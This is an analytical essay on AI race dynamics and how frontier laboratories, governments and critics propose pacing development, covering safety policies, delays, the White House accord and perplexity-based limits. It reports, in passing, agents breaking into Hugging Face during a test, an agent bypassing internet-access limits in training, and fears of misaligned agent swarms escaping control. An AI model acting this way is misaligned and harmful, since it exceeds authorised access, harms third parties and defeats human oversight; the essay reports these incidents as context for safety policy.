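In 2019 Amanda Askell, Miles Brundage and Gillian Hadfield treated safety as a collective action problem, in which each company would accept the drawbacks of caution if it could count on the others to do the same. They argued that companies cooperate more easily when they trust each other, share in the gains, lose little if a partner cheats, gain little by cheating themselves, and all suffer if cooperation fails. They suggested joint safety research, more openness, and incentives to follow common standards.

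Most of these conditions have a counterpart in the formal models. For example, enmity falls when competitors hold shares in one another's success, and Google's stake in Anthropic has this effect only on Google's side. *The IAEA Solution* analyses another kind of bargain, in which a follower agrees not to pursue one dangerous technology and the leader shares other discoveries in return.

Stephen Cave and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh warned in 2018 that describing AI development as a race is risky even if no race is under way, because it makes haste seem necessary and turns potential partners into opponents. Such talk may then start a real race. *Don’t Bet the Future on Winning an AI Arms Race* adds that what one side regards as a sensible hedge can look like aggression to the other.

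*Against racing to AGI* (2025) applies a similar argument to the claim that a country or company must race because its opponents will. If racing makes opponents more likely to race, it helps create the danger used to justify it. This objection is weaker when an opponent would go at full speed regardless of what others did.

### Anthropic's "race to the top"

Amodei believes competition can also spread caution. He describes a "race to the top" in which a company shows that responsible practices are possible and uses market pressure to get other companies to adopt them. He asks people who join Anthropic because of a particular practice to tell the companies they turned down. He writes that once a few people have done so, those companies almost always become more interested in the practice.

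He concedes that although a leading company has more influence over its rivals, being ahead also accelerates the field. In a footnote he adds that the race to the top still works to some extent for a company that isn't leading.

thezvi uses that concession against him. If Anthropic could influence others from second place, it would not need to push the frontier forward to do so. By racing towards superintelligence in order to set an example, it encourages its rivals to race there too, and thezvi considers the safety standards at Anthropic's "top" woefully inadequate anyway. He also suspects that some candidates praise a practice mainly because they want to seem a good fit for the company, which would give its rivals a false idea of how much the practice matters to recruits.

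The model of Armstrong and colleagues gives a rough estimate of how much an extra competitor must do to offset the risk it adds. When capabilities are public, enmity (e) is 0.5 and µ is 1, adding a third team to a race between two raises the chance of disaster from 42% to 53%. To bring the chance back to 42%, the newcomer would have to set an example that reduces enmity among all three teams from 0.5 to about 0.35. It could also make safety easier to achieve, for instance by publishing methods that others can use, but the model can't represent that.

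In at least one clear case, a rival followed Anthropic's example. OpenAI matched Anthropic's commitment to give outside evaluators the same access as an employee, though thezvi reports that neither company has fully done so. Nobody has measured how much competition from Anthropic sped up model development at OpenAI and Google.

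## Deciding when to slow down

A laboratory can also respond to a dangerous race by slowing its own work. The industry calls this pacing, which means holding back capability gains so that safety work can keep up, without stopping development. Pacing lets rivals gain ground and delays any benefits of the next model. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) mentions that his father died of a disease that became curable a few years later. But a laboratory that continues at full speed may build a dangerous model before it knows how to control it.

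Nobody knows how near that point is. Amodei worried in September that within six to 12 months a swarm of misaligned agents could take over the entire internet. Pachocki expects models only slightly better than OpenAI's best to have transformative new abilities, but he does not know what they will be. Laboratories often learn what a model can do only after training it, so they may cross a dangerous threshold before they notice it.

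### What a delay has to achieve

Waiting has option value if the laboratory could learn or build something in the meantime that would change its decision. A simple version of the condition is that waiting pays if

p × q × D > C

Here p is the chance that the next model would cause a disaster if the laboratory went ahead now, q is the chance that the delay would prevent that disaster, D is the damage, and C is the cost of the delay.

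Suppose, with invented numbers, that a disaster would cause a loss of 1,000 units, the delay causes a loss of 10, and the probability of disaster without the delay (p) is 5%. The delay is worthwhile if its chance of preventing the disaster (q) is more than 20%. If p is only 0.5%, even a delay that was certain to work would cause a larger loss than it prevented on average. If the laboratory has nothing useful to do with the time, or would go ahead whatever it found, q is zero and the delay has no benefit to offset the loss.

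Amodei used to reject slowdowns for this last reason. When campaigners called for a pause in 2023, he thought nobody knew how to use the extra time. The models of that year couldn't act coherently in the world or deceive anyone to a significant degree, so he compares studying their alignment to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. He considers today's models a rich source of evidence about how alignment succeeds and fails. He thinks an extra year or two before AI reaches critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk, if researchers used it well.

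His argument about 2023 applies only to research that needs advanced models. *The Pacing of the Frontier* (thezvi) lists better interpretability (understanding what happens inside a model) and stronger control mechanisms among the uses for extra time, but also a well-funded industry of independent auditors with plenty of practice. Auditors could have started practising on the models of 2023.

A laboratory can also use up its lead too early. If it delays a model for three months and the model turns out to be harmless, it has less time to spare for a dangerous one later. If it waits for proof of danger, that proof may come from an accident. *Developing AI Risk Management With the Same Ambition and Urgency* (Karnofsky, 2024) describes a similar dilemma for policymakers, in which early rules may be badly designed and late ones leave people exposed in the meantime. Karnofsky, who joined Anthropic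 soon afterwards, favoured "if-then commitments", in which a company states in advance what it will do if its models gain a certain ability. He expected the first versions to be vague and wanted companies to revise them often.

### Promises made in advance

OpenAI made an early promise of this kind in its 2018 Charter. It said it would stop competing with, and start helping, any safety-conscious project that shared its values and came close to building AGI first. The Charter suggests a better-than-even chance of success within two years as a typical trigger.

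Some forecasters' dates for automated AI research would put a laboratory within two years of AGI. OpenAI still competes with Anthropic, though, and the charter clause that commits OpenAI to assist a careful rival close to AGI gives nobody else the power to decide whether a rival is close enough or careful enough. If OpenAI has already reached AGI, as Brockman believes, no rival can get there first.

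OpenAI's *Governance of superintelligence* (2023) suggested that developers could agree to cap the yearly growth of AI capability at the frontier, with an international authority to inspect the largest projects. *Coordinated Pausing*, from the Centre for the Governance of AI, proposed pauses triggered by test results. A developer whose model showed dangerous capabilities would pause certain work, other developers would hear of it and pause related work, and all of them would resume only after meeting safety thresholds. The developer that found the problem would therefore not fall behind its competitors by reporting it.

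Anthropic wrote the best-known rule for a single company, the Responsible Scaling Policy of September 2023. Under it, Anthropic would hold back a model that was too dangerous for its existing safeguards. It also promised to define each level of danger, including the warning signs, before building a model at the level below. Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* found that Anthropic had not fully kept this second promise when it released Claude Opus 4, its first model at the third level, in May 2025. Its policy described the abilities that would mark the fourth level, but not the detailed tests it had promised. Anthropic replied that a revision in October 2024 had made the 2023 text outdated.

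In February 2026 Anthropic replaced the pledge. The third version of its policy no longer commits the company to pause if it lacks a significant lead over its competitors, Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026). *Anthropic's pause is the most expensive alarm*, a forum post about an imagined emergency, quotes the new rule. When Anthropic is ahead, it must delay development and deployment "as needed" until it has a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained or has used up its lead.

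The reason for the change is that a pause by Anthropic alone may do little to prevent a disaster if an equally careless rival is level with it. In models of the race, too, only a clear leader can be cautious. But Anthropic has to estimate its own lead, and the lower its estimate, the less the rule requires of it. It was tied with OpenAI on public scores in November, so the rule may not have required any delay.

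### June to September 2026

In June, Anthropic called for a global agreement to pause or at least slow frontier model development, according to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic calls for global pause in AI development before humans lose control* (2026). In July, more than 1,100 people signed "Pacing the Frontier", a letter that had circulated among staff at the laboratories. The AI Daily Brief lists Amodei and Pachocki among the signatories, along with Meta's AI chief scientist, Shengjia Zhao, and Google DeepMind's chief strategy officer, Jasjeet Sekhon. The signatories argued that competition prevents any company or country from slowing down alone.

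OpenAI soon slowed down on its own anyway, because its agents had broken into the AI company Hugging Face during a test in July. It paused some of the reinforcement learning for its latest models for two weeks and kept its largest planned training run on hold until 28 August, according to its *Path to Astra* (2026). OpenAI began releasing GPT-6 Astra to customers six days after that run restarted.

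On 12 September Amodei published his first essay on pacing. Two things had changed his mind since the spring: AI was contributing far more to its own development, and the Hugging Face attack had shown what a swarm of agents might attempt. He proposed three steps:

1. Each laboratory gives outside evaluators ongoing access like that of an employee, so that they can check whether it keeps its promises.
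2. Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to unchecked progress, with help from their governments where the law stands in the way.
3. Democratic governments seek an agreement with authoritarian ones, as far as anyone can verify it.

Anthropic immediately committed to the first step. Altman agreed that the frontier needed pacing and promised the same access. The Free Press Journal's *'We Are Unapologetically On Team Humanity'* reports the position he set out two days after Amodei's essay. He thought the older safety frameworks focused too much on finished models and too little on what happens while a laboratory is building them. OpenAI now writes a safety case, a reasoned argument that the risks are under control, before any large reinforcement learning run that it expects to raise capabilities meaningfully.

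OpenAI had another incident within a week, when an agent in a training run got around the limits on its internet access on 20 September. By 25 September OpenAI had announced that it would pause all other training, evaluation and use with tools for its most capable models, the Press Trust of India reported in *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026). It then shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra because the model did not reliably stay within its authorised limits in internal tests.

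These are the clearest cases of a laboratory acting on what it learned. OpenAI found a fault in a finished or nearly finished product and gave up the launch. Altman and Brockman later wrote that the September pause had a "real competitive cost", according to NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026). The setback didn't last long, since OpenAI released the stronger GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November.

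### The White House accord

On 29 September President Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The companies agreed to have internal controls, an external auditor and a board safety committee, according to the Associated Press in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to ‘self-police’ AI development* (2026). Amodei notes that the accord also recommends steps similar to embedding evaluators.

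The accord brought in laboratories that had made no such promises themselves. But it is voluntary, no court can enforce it, and it does not set a pace of development for anyone. The Washington Post, cited in The Tribune's *Human control must set limits on superintelligence, says OpenAIs Sam Altman*, reported that companies kept releasing models after the calls to slow down.

### Perplexity as a speed limit

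A shared limit needs a measure that every laboratory can use, and on 22 November Pachocki proposed perplexity in OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence*. He wants developers to agree on a level of perplexity, alongside other measurements, that none of them will pass until they can monitor AI behaviour well enough. Perplexity is e^L, where L is the pretraining loss, which laboratories already track. OpenAI reports L as log-perplexity, and a lower value means better prediction.

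Pachocki argues that the loss is a useful measure because new abilities have tended to follow when it falls. When OpenAI's models reached about 0.76, they began to produce groundbreaking mathematics. He expects the next transformative abilities at 0.68 to 0.70. OpenAI's best unreleased model is near 0.73, and the loss fell by roughly 0.016 a month between July and November. At that pace, OpenAI would reach that range in about two to three months, so the industry would have to agree on a limit by early 2027 to do so before the abilities he expects appear.

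He also worries that AI could produce an "avalanche" of discoveries about pretraining as soon as 2027, as it did in mathematics, and that research on alignment and monitoring probably won't keep up. He attributes most of this year's fall in the loss to long-term research and investment in computing, and a smaller part to automation.

Pachocki admits that perplexity leaves out a great deal. Reasoning before an answer makes a model much more capable without changing its perplexity. thezvi points out in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that OpenAI's figure barely moved in the nearly three years from GPT-4 to GPT-5.2. Over most of that period, METR's time horizon rose about sixtyfold. A limit set just below GPT-4's score would have allowed nearly all of that progress. It would also encourage laboratories to put more effort into reinforcement learning, where the limit doesn't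 apply.

Scores from different laboratories are not comparable either. Suppose one company's software splits a text into 1,000 tokens and its model has a loss of 0.76 per token, for a total of 760. If another company's model predicts the same text equally well but its software uses 800 longer tokens, its loss is 0.95 per token. Dividing the total by the number of characters instead of tokens would fix this, but the laboratories would still be using different texts, and OpenAI measures its models on its own private code. An outside body could test every laboratory's models on a secret collection of texts, though a model trained mostly on similar material would still have an advantage.

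Nobody knows the lowest possible perplexity score, because part of any text is unpredictable. As models approach that minimum, ever smaller drops would represent larger gains in ability, so limits set at equal intervals of the score would become more permissive. Google DeepMind researchers also say that a low score does not prove a model is accurate, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Pitches Perplexity Score to Set AI Safety Limits*.

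A METR employee, quoted by thezvi and writing in a personal capacity, still thinks perplexity is a much better basis for limits than computing power, because laboratories are getting more out of the same number of chips. That seems right, but perplexity would have to be one measure among several. Pachocki's plan also lacks the parts that would make it binding. International Business Times' *OpenAI Chief Scientist Proposes Industry AI Limits Tied to Perplexity Intelligence Metric* (2026) reports, citing Reuters, that he did not specify the monitoring milestone, how to measure it or who would verify it.

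### Anthropic's delay and waiting period

Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* on 30 November. He disclosed that Anthropic had planned to begin pretraining its next model in November but had put this off until January, a delay of six weeks or more, so that it could protect the weights better and improve the model's alignment. He wrote that no incident caused the delay. Anthropic will wait longer if it is not satisfied in January.

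The company used the time to find and fix more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI*. Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026) adds that dozens of technical employees have moved to safety and related work in recent months, mostly from the pretraining, reinforcement learning and inference teams, and that more than 100 others are moving too. Small-scale research continued throughout.

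How much a six-week delay costs depends on the lead and on how much of the lost progress that research recovers:

share of lead lost = delay × (1 − share recovered) / lead

*Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) quotes Amodei's view that American laboratories are rarely more than "a few months apart". The table uses three months for "a few" and also includes his range for the lead over China. The shares recovered are assumptions.

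| Lead before the delay | Nothing recovered | One-third recovered | Two-thirds recovered |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 46% | 31% | 15% |
| 6 months | 23% | 15% | 8% |
| 12 months | 12% | 8% | 4% |

A laboratory that is three months ahead could therefore lose up to nearly half its lead. Small experiments can find better methods for the January run, but they can't replace what researchers learn from training at full size. Anthropic may not have had a three-month lead, since OpenAI was level with it on public scores. If the two were level, Anthropic could fall up to six weeks behind. Any pauses by OpenAI would reduce that loss, because a lead shrinks only by the difference between the two laboratories' delays.

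Anthropic is trying out a second rule. For 14 days after it trains a model that advances the frontier, it will not use that model for research aimed at making future models more capable. Safety and security research is exempt. Amodei wants Congress to require every frontier laboratory to wait 60 to 90 days after a large gain in capability, and to let an agency extend that period. According to Freedom Bunker, he compares the idea to a control rod in a nuclear reactor.

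The 14-day wait delays research very little at present, because researchers can keep using the previous model. Suppose the old model makes research 1.7 times as fast as it would be without AI, and the new one would make it twice as fast. In 14 days with the old model, researchers would do what would take 23.8 days without AI, instead of 28, which would put them about two days behind at the new pace. A 75-day wait would put them about 11 days behind.

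The rule would matter far more if AI began to build its own successors in days. If every model had to wait before helping to make the next, a 14-day rule would allow at most 26 generations a year, a 60-day rule six, and a 90-day rule four. METR learned that Anthropic had finished three internal models between July and October, so a legal wait of 60 to 90 days might already be longer than the gap between models. A laboratory could try to avoid the wait by splitting a large improvement into several smaller ones, each too small to trigger the rule.

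The waiting period is one of five principles that Amodei proposes for a federal law. Companies would have to assess a frontier model's risks when they start training it, when they first use it internally, and before they release it. Government agencies or licensed auditors would test the models, and embedded evaluators would check the companies' practices. The authorities could block the training or release of a model that did not meet the safety standard for its level of capability. States could pass stricter laws, and companies that complied with the federal law could still be sued for carelessness.

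### Altman and Brockman's limit on superintelligence

Hours later Altman and Brockman published *People must remain in control of the future*. They argue that even a perfectly aligned AI could escape human control if it were far beyond human understanding, so there should be a limit on how much smarter than people AI becomes. The limit could rise as safety techniques improve and people's abilities grow, but laboratories would have to demonstrate adequate safeguards before passing each threshold. Mint's *‘People must remain in control of future’* quotes their reason for wanting shared standards, which is that more careful companies are at a disadvantage without them.

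They also wrote that OpenAI would rather never build superintelligence than surrender humanity's control over its future. In *Planning for AGI and beyond* (2023), OpenAI had written that stopping AGI for ever was neither possible nor desirable. The two statements are compatible, but the newer one names a condition under which OpenAI itself would stop.

OpenAI wants the laboratories to agree on the limits, while Amodei wants the law to impose them. Diario TI's *OpenAI propone limitar cuánto puede superar la IA a las personas* notes that Altman and Brockman give governments no specific role. They also don't set the first limit, name a verifier or propose a penalty for companies that ignore the limit. Their thresholds have the advantage of following capability directly, whereas Amodei's waiting period runs for a fixed time whether or not the safety work is finished, unless the agency extends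 it.

### Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI

All three companies, or their owners, signed the accord, but their leaders have committed to less than Amodei or Altman have. Hassabis said in January that he thought he would support a pause if every competitor joined it. Meanwhile, Google has released four Gemini 4 models since mid-October, and Freedom Bunker quotes Google executive Logan Kilpatrick as having seen "early signs of recursive self-improvement" in September.

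Zuckerberg suggested in September that an industry-wide slowdown wasn't necessary. He pointed out that Meta had voluntarily delayed a Muse model over safety and security concerns (ETV Bharat, *Zuckerberg Says Meta Delayed Muse AI Launch Over Safety Concerns*, 2026). Musk replied to Amodei's first essay with "Dario is right", but his company has kept training new Grok models. *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* (Common Dreams, 2026) describes Amodei's plan as more detailed and more explicit about limits than the proposals from OpenAI, Google, Microsoft and xAI.

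If these laboratories continue at full speed, a delay at Anthropic lets Google catch up or move ahead. Meta and xAI were about seven months behind last summer, so a six-week delay would not by itself let them catch up.

### Whether the delays are genuine

Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, a sceptical blog post, points out that outsiders cannot verify Anthropic's delay. Nobody outside the company saw the original November date or will see the day pretraining starts, and Anthropic alone decides when its safety work is good enough. Its products also kept coming out on time, including Fable 5.2 ten days before the share listing. The post adds that Anthropic had already disclosed the delay to investors as a business risk in its October prospectus.

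The prospectus makes the delay more believable, as the post concedes, because a false statement in a prospectus could have legal consequences. It doesn't show that Anthropic gave up much by delaying. Anthropic has been short of computing power, and chips not used for pretraining can serve customers or run other research. Mythos, which Anthropic held back from February to June, is a stronger example of sacrifice. Amodei wrote in October that holding it back had probably lost Anthropic "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead".

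Charlie Bullock of LawAI, a legal research group, judges Anthropic by its lobbying. He agrees with much of Amodei's plan but points out that the only federal bill the company has supported was an industry draft that would have overridden some state laws and let the government block a model only when catastrophic harm was imminent. Amodei now promises to make his five principles one of his top priorities. Bullock predicts that Anthropic will keep opposing strong laws, and its response to the first serious bill in the new Congress will test that prediction.

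Others fear that the rules would favour the companies that propose them. Brivael Le Pogam, who co-founded the video start-up Argil, argues that the largest laboratories can afford the lawyers and would shut newcomers out. He also objects that Amodei has no plan for keeping the regulators honest. Amodei wants to limit the rules to companies at or near the frontier, which would spare small firms but could still discourage newcomers from trying to join the leaders.

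Enforcement is the weakest part of every scheme so far. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, thezvi doubts that anyone could write a risk-report requirement that a determined company couldn't game. A company could also game the waiting period, because it decides which research counts as safety work. An embedded evaluator could check the training schedule and see what staff used a new model for, but could not block a training run without legal authority.

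### China, antitrust law and Washington

Amodei rejects a full pause partly because he does not want authoritarian states to build powerful AI first. This objection is weaker against a delay of weeks, because six weeks would use up only 12–23% of a lead of six to 12 months, even if Anthropic made up none of the lost time. American restraint would also slow China somewhat, according to AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier*, because Chinese companies would have less capable models to copy and less advanced methods to steal. A delay of a year or two could exceed the whole lead, so it would need either an agreement with China or tighter limits on China's access to chips, which Amodei supports.

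Antitrust law restricts what the companies can agree on. The Sherman Act forbids competitors in the United States from making agreements that unreasonably restrain trade, and a joint promise to delay new products could look like one, whatever its purpose. A company may delay its own model without breaking that rule, and common safety standards are easier to defend than a common release date. A limit imposed by law would also avoid the problem. Amodei thinks some forms of coordination need government support. Altman wrote that OpenAI did not have to wait for an exemption to start. That is true of safety cases and outside audits, but less clearly true of shared limits on training.

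Trump could veto such a law. He has dismissed calls for regulation, and on the day he signed the accord he vowed never to "stifle" AI. *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight* (Stanton, 2026) reports that Democrats will control both houses of Congress from January, but they would need many Republican votes to override a veto. Huang also opposes Amodei's approach. In June 2025 he said he disagreed with almost everything Amodei said about AI, and argued that developers who want it to be safe should work in the open. Huang has a financial interest in avoiding a slowdown, because his company sells most of the chips that would go unbought, but openness would help outsiders check the laboratories' claims.

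### Critics who want far more

Andrew Yoon of CivAI, an AI safety non-profit, thinks the proposed waiting periods are too short. In his view, nothing in Amodei's plan would prevent a dramatic acceleration from today's pace, and the industry could still get dangerously close to full recursive self-improvement. Alek Westover and Nathan Sheffield of the AI Futures Project object to approving models one at a time because nobody can reliably tell how dangerous a future model will be, so companies might carry on as before with official approval.

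Amodei's estimate supports the complaint that the six-week delay was too short. He thought an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk, and six weeks is between 6% and 12% of that. It was long enough to fix thousands of security faults, but progress in understanding models' internal reasoning is likely to take much longer. The comparison is a little unfair, because he never expected Anthropic to provide all the extra time alone.

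thezvi wants Amodei to say whether he would favour an indefinite pause if every relevant country and company took part. Amodei calls a pause undesirable as well as infeasible, and thezvi presumes that he would oppose a full one even then. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar have already answered the question for themselves. Their Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, introduced in September, would halt advanced AI development until Congress passes comprehensive rules and would permanently outlaw AI that surpasses human intellectual abilities. Regulators would then need a test for surpassing human abilities, which the laboratories and their critics have not managed to agree on even for AGI.
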